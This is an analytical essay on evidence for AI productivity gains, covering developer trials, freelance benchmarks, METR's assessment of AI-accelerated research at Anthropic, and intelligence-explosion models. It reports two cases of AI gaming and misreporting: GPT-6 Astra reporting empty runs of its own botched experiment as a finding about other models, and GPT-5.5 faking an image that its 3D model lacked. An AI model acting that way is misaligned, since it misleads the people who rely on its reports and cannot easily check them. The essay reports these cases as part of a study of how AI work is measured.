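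METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers kept the work that AI helps with most out of the study. Some refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

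Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The saving across all ten is 27.5%. If the developer submits only those seven to a trial, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants were less likely to finish a job if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. Developers also often did something else while an agent worked in the background, which made their work hard to time.

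METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much the speed-up has grown. METR's later *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the results suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". That is plausible given what the developers told METR, but the intervals alone don't establish it.

METR is considering several new designs. It could set fixed tasks, run shorter and better-paid experiments, or allow AI for all of one developer's work and forbid it for all of another's. The last design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but it would deter even more of those who don't want to work without AI.

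Time savings would be hard to measure even if every developer followed a trial's instructions. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of engineers who use coding agents, found that they often give the agents unfamiliar work or tasks they would otherwise have put off. If an agent takes one hour to do a task that would have taken ten by hand, but that nobody would have done by hand, the engineer has gained work of unknown value rather than saved nine hours. A trial with a fixed list of tasks leaves out this extra work, while an employee asked about time savings may count all nine hours.

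### Novices, experts and other occupations

Other trials have found clear gains for programmers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises one with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which productivity rose by an average of 26%. Most of the gain went to junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code sped up little or not at all, so the trial agrees with METR's first result more than the average suggests. Becker and colleagues would add that such trials counted output, which AI can inflate.

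Finishing a task faster can also cause problems later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), separate groups of programmers wrote code with and without agents. Everyone then answered questions about the code and extended it without an agent. The agents improved accuracy on the original task but harmed understanding. The programmers who had used them were no more accurate on the extension, but still preferred having them.

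Customer service shows a similar split between novices and experts. *Generative AI at Work* followed 5,172 support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. This design provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that top performers got faster but gave worse service, as measured by customers' ratings and by a more objective measure based on repeat contacts.

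In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with AI made 50% more ads per worker, and independent raters judged their text to be better. A human pair has two workers and a person with an AI counts as one, so a person with an AI made about three-quarters as many ads in total as two people did.

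### What a trial can show, and how quickly it ages

A benchmark could not have produced these results, because it doesn't include a person using the AI. Someone who works with AI has to write instructions, wait, read the output and fix it. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 49% of the 67 engineers who described how they had lost time mentioned wrong or low-quality output, and 18% mentioned the work of checking it. A trial includes all this time and compares the total with how long the work would have taken without AI. Because assignment is random, the comparison also isn't distorted if keen AI users were already faster.

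The main weakness of trials is that they take months to plan, run and analyse, and the models change in the meantime. METR's first trial was unusually quick, yet it tested tools from February to June 2025. If time horizons have kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR estimated in January 2026, they have grown about 18-fold since June 2025. Ju and Aral first posted their results in March 2025 and were still revising the paper in October 2026. According to the registry entry for *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a trial with sales and support staff at a large technology firm took several quarters of 2024 and 2025 just to run.

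In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* stated that every productivity study in its review had tested tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents. This is slightly overstated, because Cursor included an agent during METR's first trial. But agents can now do much longer jobs than they could during that trial, and the best randomised evidence about them is METR's second study, which METR itself considers unreliable. Sceptics who cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools therefore have weak evidence, and champions have no trial that shows a large speed-up for experts.

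### Thousands of office tasks, rated by workers

Testing the AI without a human partner is quicker and lets researchers cover far more occupations. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do at work. They used GPT-4 to choose tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, which excluded most purely physical work. For each task they wrote one or two realistic examples with all the necessary information, and gave each example to 5 of 41 models.

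People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share that scored at least 7 ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for written tasks in installation and repair.

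Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they improve gradually at short and long tasks alike. The researchers found a rising tide. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% success in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. Failure rates were halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

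That sounds far slower than a time horizon that doubles every four months. But from the same data, Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimates. Both figures come from one formula, which adds a model's release date to the kind of curve METR uses:

log-odds of success = α + δR − β · log₁₀(T)

Here R is the release date in years, T is the human time and α is a constant. Each year of progress raises the log-odds by δ, and each tenfold increase in length lowers them by β. A task twice as long lowers them by 0.30β, because log₁₀(2) is about 0.30. The time that progress needs to make up for this is

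doubling time = 0.30 · β / δ

A short doubling time can therefore result from fast progress (a high δ) or from task length having little effect on success (a low β). In the MIT data, β was only 0.27. Average success across all the models fell from about 63% on one-hour tasks to 57% on ten-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimated a β of 1.08 from METR's 2025 data, and with that value success would have fallen from 63% to 37%.

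A doubling time of 2.7 months with β = 0.27 implies that δ is about 0.36 a year. At that rate, raising success from 60% to 80%, which halves the failures, takes 2.7 years. With METR's β of 1.08, the same yearly progress would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. METR's actual doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 implies a δ of about 0.9. The comparison is rough because the slope and the doubling time come from different versions of METR's data, but it suggests that the chance of success on a given task has been rising about two and a half times as fast in METR's software tests as in general office work, even though the doubling time is shorter for office work.

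Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates because, if the curve were almost flat, a trivial improvement would produce a very short doubling time.

Task length matters much less in the MIT data than in METR's. The MIT researchers checked whether METR's very short tasks made its curve steep, but β was still 0.99 without them. Errors in people's estimates of task length could flatten the MIT curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of work is a more likely explanation. Long programming tasks fail often because one wrong step can stop a program from working, while a report with one weak paragraph may still be usable.

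The design of the test may also have helped the AI. A task may take a person two days because they have to find documents and talk to colleagues, but the researchers had already put that information in the prompt. They also limited answers to 700 words. A rater can approve a sales plan that looks sensible but would have failed in practice. These are reasons to think that 60% overestimates how much of such work AI could take over.

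Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will give usable answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time. They consider this an upper bound, because companies may not be able to keep increasing compute so quickly. Champions can reply that the data end in 2025 and include none of the models behind this year's acceleration. The data are less encouraging on reliability, because by the fitted curve, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less throughout the period.

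### Whole freelance projects

MIT FutureTech announced an earlier version of the study in *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), which mentions that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. A model can evidently write acceptable answers to most office questions and still be unable to deliver a finished job.

The best evidence on finished jobs comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), which tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI's work passes if most of them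 think a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Nearly half of the failed projects were poor quality, sometimes at the level of a child's drawing, and more than a third were incomplete. Some videos stopped early, and some houses changed shape between views.

The scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that number covered only the 218 projects the evaluation had reached before US export controls interrupted it.

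Part of the increase came from a better test set-up. The early agents could spend up to $30 per project. The newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to use. They also had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. These changes make the test more realistic, since a company would use the best set-up it could get, but harder to use as a measure of how much the models themselves improved.

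Even so, the odds of success on the index rose about sevenfold in nine months, whereas a δ of 0.36 would raise them by about 43% in a year. The two tests may differ because agents with tools have recently improved much faster than models that only write answers, or because the MIT data end before the jump. The index also began with so few successes that a handful of projects could change its growth rate considerably.

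The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less successful on freelance projects that took people longer, and may have been slightly more successful. Current models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The time a task takes a person is therefore a good guide to its difficulty for AI in software, but not in much other work, so forecasters can't assume that a model able to do METR's week-long programming tasks can also do week-long jobs in other fields.

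Progress on such projects will also be expensive to track, because AI judges them poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human judges' overall pass rate for older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking around, which AI agents are still bad at.

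Higher scores wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether, because the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, a large part of many professions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job.

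Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work come closer to a whole job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the models had to find context and use tools. That round covered 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the remaining problems. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and checking the experiment would have meant redoing much of the work.

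The average also leaves out some progress, because Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now have AI do part of that work.

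## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Companies that build AI models employ people to do work similar to that of Epoch AI's staff, who study models. This work includes running experiments and fixing training code. If AI speeds it up, the companies can build better models sooner, and those models may speed it up further. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the forecast by some champions that superhuman AI will exist within a year or two relies heavily on it.

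METR has started testing a way to measure part of the effect. Its second trial with software developers had problems because people held back the jobs they most wanted AI for. The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this by giving everyone the same job, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further), and eight hours of active working time. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

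That is a large gain between two models, but this job can be scored exactly with a timer, unlike most research. The pilot also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or whether companies get better models sooner when their researchers work faster. Showing that requires the companies' own records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined such records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. They studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

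To measure progress, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR included unreleased models and dated them by when most employees could use them. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one was about 15.

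The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it allows only for errors in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

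METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it can't publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Not everyone on the team agreed. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only tasks with clear instructions and results. Epoch AI similarly warned that the acceleration of 2024 may not have extended to work that is harder to verify.

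Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

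METR's independence was limited in other ways. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and halfway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. None of this is a reason to think METR got the answer wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

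Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic called a higher figure plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

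On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the announcement does not confirm METR's measurement.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was before. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) makes clear that METR had no decisive evidence on this point. Anthropic's staff also disagreed with one another, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

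AI seems to help mostly by making experiments quicker to try. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now test far more of them. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Another explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's speed-up came from reasoning training, as OpenAI's had earlier. Agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's similar one may not have depended on them either. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but claims that AI is the main reason the pace is still high a year later. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this claim, so the 80% figure is much weaker public evidence than the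 speed-up itself.

The index may instead have made a single jump when Anthropic moved to Mythos, a larger family of models, which would raise the score once without making later progress faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support this reading but the newer unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, which also matched the data well. That version still has a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

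Informed people disagreed about how surprising METR's finding was. Mowshowitz says the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised. He thinks the result fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, and notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, included an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

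### What agents finish on their own at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its researchers use AI, although no independent party collected the data. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents had finished, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, as The Rundown AI notes in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

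The odds of success rose from about 0.30 to 0.85, nearly tripling in seven months. METR's software tests imply a rise of only about 70% over the same period, if we use the slope and doubling time from the comparison with office work. The comparison is rough because researchers may have delegated different tasks in October than in March. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is improving only on benchmarks.

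The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A project that needs both must still wait for the inference code, even if agents save time on the training runs.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as an AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. An AI can fit this definition without being reliable. The October results show that agents can complete some jobs that last days, yet fail more than half of the delegated jobs that last a few hours.

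OpenAI also warned that the overall pace of progress would probably rise less than its measures of research activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. One easily misread measure is that OpenAI's agents run for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher works. This figure counts running time, not discoveries, as *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, so an agent that works all night and fails raises it as much as one that succeeds.

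At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth a lot of computing power, though a company trying to automate research might also spend heavily before the results justify it.

### Naam's comparison with the charts

Ramez Naam uses these records, and similar ones from Google, to test the time horizons that champions extrapolate. He converts a model's score on the Epoch index into a METR-style horizon at 80% success, then divides that horizon by the one the company observed on its own work.

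| Source of the estimated 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's index score | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| The best index score on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The estimate for 1 September is 26.7 hours, more than three working days. Dividing it by the multiples in that row gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published its data with the Gemini 4 Argon model. The same-model comparison is the fairest of the three because it doesn't compare one company's model with another, more capable one.

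Naam attributes the gap to the tidiness of benchmark tasks. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such records, but thinks they should now change their minds.

The 80% threshold makes the gap look especially wide. If OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks around the middle of the two-to-four-hour range, a logistic curve through those points puts their 50% horizon at a little over two hours, about 11 times their 80% horizon. On METR's tests, GPT-5's 50% horizon was only 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If newer models have a similar curve on METR's tests, Naam's multiple of 33 for OpenAI falls to about 17 at 50% success. This rough calculation suggests that around half of the 33-fold gap comes from agents being less reliable on short jobs than one would expect from benchmarks.

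Naam's addendum addresses three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. This could change the multiples, but only an enormous error would remove them. METR's direct tests also found that recent models can finish some tasks that take people a week, so the gap isn't just a product of Naam's conversion.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Anthropic hasn't released task data as detailed as OpenAI's, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Without those data, nobody can rule out the objection. But Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same score on Epoch's index, so a lead large enough to close a 33-fold gap would have to come from unreleased models or much better ways of using them.

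The objection about impossible tasks is harder to dismiss. A researcher may ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, whereas people have already completed most of the tasks in METR's tests. Even a modest share of impossible tasks makes an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80%, however short the tasks are.

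A constant share of impossible tasks would lower the internal horizon but wouldn't slow its growth, so it can't explain Naam's other finding. He found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. The slowdown might be explained by a change in the tasks, because people delegate harder jobs as agents get better, and OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work.

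Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon does not show how long a job an agent can do unsupervised in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding at Anthropic, because METR attributes most of the speed-up there to AI helping people. An agent that fails at half of its longer jobs can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot.

### What makes models better

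To judge whether faster research will lead to still faster research, one needs a theory of where progress comes from. A common one starts with effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from each unit of training compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Anthropic calls such improvements "compute multipliers".

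Finding improvements takes research labour, which people or AI can supply, and more compute for experiments. Better AI can therefore create a feedback loop by supplying more research labour, which finds more improvements, which make AI better. The loop doesn't need extra chips if the improvements are large enough.

But ideas get harder to find. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A company can make each of those gains only once. Later gains take more work, so a laboratory with constant labour and compute would gradually slow down.

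Even if AI is speeding up progress today, progress could therefore either keep accelerating or slow down again. If agents doubled every researcher's output and then stopped getting more useful, progress would speed up at first, then slow as ideas became harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to add more research than the next improvement requires.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

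Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. She assumes that better software has doubled the pace of capability progress, while training compute is growing no faster than before.

Growth rates of things that multiply together can be added. Let c be the old growth rate of training compute and s the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The old total was c + s, and the new total is twice that. If compute still contributes only c, efficiency has to contribute the rest:

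new growth rate of efficiency = 2(c + s) − c = 2s + c

This is 2 + c/s times the old rate. Cotra's figure of roughly 2.5 to 3 follows if compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress. She then widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Her next assumption is that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important. She uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

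rate of discovery = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If the compute available for experiments follows its past trend, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been using up the easier ones faster for several months, while its human workforce has grown at about the old rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more extra labour to keep the pace at double. She raises her estimate to about 10 and says much higher or lower figures are plausible.

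A tenfold speed-up in this sense would help more than giving every researcher nine colleagues, because teammates have to coordinate and often duplicate each other's work. Cotra compares it to working in a bubble where researchers get ten days for every day that passes outside.

The answer is sensitive to the inputs. With equal weights, making efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast takes 6.3 times the labour, before any allowance for harder ideas. With a labour exponent of 0.7 it would take only 3.7 times, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would take 21 times. METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's overall pace matters just as much. If that pace is 1.3 times the old one, at the low end of what METR considers unsurprising, the same steps with equal weights give a labour speed-up of only 2.1 to 2.6.

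Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had made them slower.

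A tenfold speed-up would also require AI to help with much more than programming. If coding was half of a researcher's work, the same kind of formula implies that an eightfold rise in code output raises total research output only 2.8-fold. Without help on anything else, code output would have to rise a hundredfold to produce a tenfold gain. So either agents already help a great deal with choosing, running and interpreting experiments, or the speed-up is well below tenfold.

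### Where the loop could weaken

Even if Cotra's estimate is right, it describes only the present. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He considers it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

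He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

better AI → more research labour → more total research effort → better AI

A moderate rise in the capability index seems to have produced a big rise in research labour, so Davidson now thinks better AI increases research labour much more than he had believed. In a revised version, he adds that this holds if one takes METR's findings at face value, and that it is unclear whether the gain comes from coding or from better performance at research more generally.

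However, more labour might not produce much more research if everyone is waiting for chips to run experiments. Some economists think the slowest-growing input sets the pace. If so, extra labour should have achieved little at Anthropic, because compute did not start growing faster. Davidson argues that a doubled pace rules out this strong version of the bottleneck. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, when labour has grown much more than compute, which he always thought was more plausible.

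Some methods may also work only in very large training runs. If much algorithmic progress depends on discovering and using them, a company with a fixed amount of compute would run out of ways to improve, however many AI researchers it had. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how closely it examined them.

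The last link is how much better AI gets for a given amount of research. Davidson reasons that if AI assistance didn't cause all of the recent speed-up, then research must have become more productive, perhaps because of advances in reinforcement learning. Someone who doubts AI's contribution should therefore have more confidence in this link. But that inference may not hold. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic got a one-time boost from a method that OpenAI already had, and it can't repeat that boost.

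### When improvement sustains itself

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turns the question into a mathematical model. It keeps the number of human researchers and the number of chips fixed, so progress can accelerate only through better AI. The basic equation is

growth of A per unit of time = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β represents ideas getting harder to find.

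Better technology increases research in two ways, and neither can replace the other. It raises what Tadepalli calls capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

If AI can do half of the tasks needed for research, people still have to do the rest, so even unlimited AI labour can increase total research only about sixfold, using the model's central value for how well one task substitutes for another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI can do every task but the available chips can run only enough AI researchers to match the human staff, total research only doubles. To speed up research greatly, a company needs AI that can do nearly every task and uses little enough computing power that the company can run a huge number of copies.

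The conditions for an intelligence explosion are

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here η measures how quickly efficiency rises with better technology, and μ measures how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. If returns are above 1, each doubling of cumulative research contributes more than the next one requires. If either kind of return stays below 1, progress eventually slows.

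Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons and the lengths of tasks people do at work. The central estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its estimated distribution, 49% of the draws produced an explosion.

A result just above 1 may not look explosive at first. Once research has settled into the model's long-run pattern, doubling cumulative research raises the growth rate of technology by only about 5% if the result is 1.07, and lowers it by about a third if the result is 0.45. People watching a laboratory for a year might not be able to tell a slowly strengthening feedback loop from one that was about to fade, especially if other causes were also speeding up progress.

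The 49% figure leaves out the possibility that a lack of compute for training or experiments holds progress back, so it is not a forecast of what will happen to AI. Including this bottleneck, the kind Davidson takes most seriously, would lower the chance of an explosion. Naam's comparison also casts doubt on the estimate of capability returns, which relies on METR's horizons. If horizons are growing more slowly on real research than on METR's tests, capability returns are lower too, though they would have to be much lower before they replaced efficiency as the main obstacle.

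Other estimates of the loop's strength differ widely. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, found that software was probably improving faster than the required research effort was growing. They concluded that once AI could fully automate its own development, it might create far more advanced systems within months, even with fixed compute, although they considered that limit a major obstacle.

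In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam argued that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable with Tadepalli's, this implies returns of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Tadepalli's interval. Naam wrote this in September, before METR reported a doubled pace at Anthropic. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies.

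The case that progress at Anthropic has accelerated is fairly good, at least on well-specified tasks, but the case that it will keep accelerating is much weaker. One year of faster progress can't show whether the gains will outrun the growing difficulty of research, and nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's public scores have risen in a roughly straight line since the speed-up began. We would expect a steeper straight line from a single boost, but it could also result from AI adding more and more labour while ideas get harder to find.

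Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. He doubts that society could cope with that pace.

Better data on efficiency would narrow the disagreement most. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulation runs with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

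## Safety and spread of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of how long AI takes to become reliable at a job where a mistake can kill someone. When an experiment fails in an AI laboratory, the laboratory usually loses some computing time and can try again. Sceptics have cited self-driving cars for years because executives promised huge numbers of them by about 2020 and didn't deliver them.

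### Promises for 2020

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?* (Piper, 2020) lists similar announcements for 2020 by General Motors (GM), Toyota, Honda and Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Business Insider predicted in a 2016 headline that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020.

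In March 2018 Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it would build up to 20,000 cars for Waymo's robotaxi (driverless taxi) service in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla owners would be able to send their cars out to pick up passengers. "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road," he said, according to Inc42's *Elon Musk Promises A Million “Self-Driving Robotaxis” By 2020*. He added that the robotaxis would need regulators' approval.

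The fleets of the time were tiny. Google's 55 cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. At the end of 2019, Waymo ran cars with nobody in the driver's seat in an area of around 50 square miles, according to Inverse (2019). Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. Its robotaxis started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in each car's front passenger seat.

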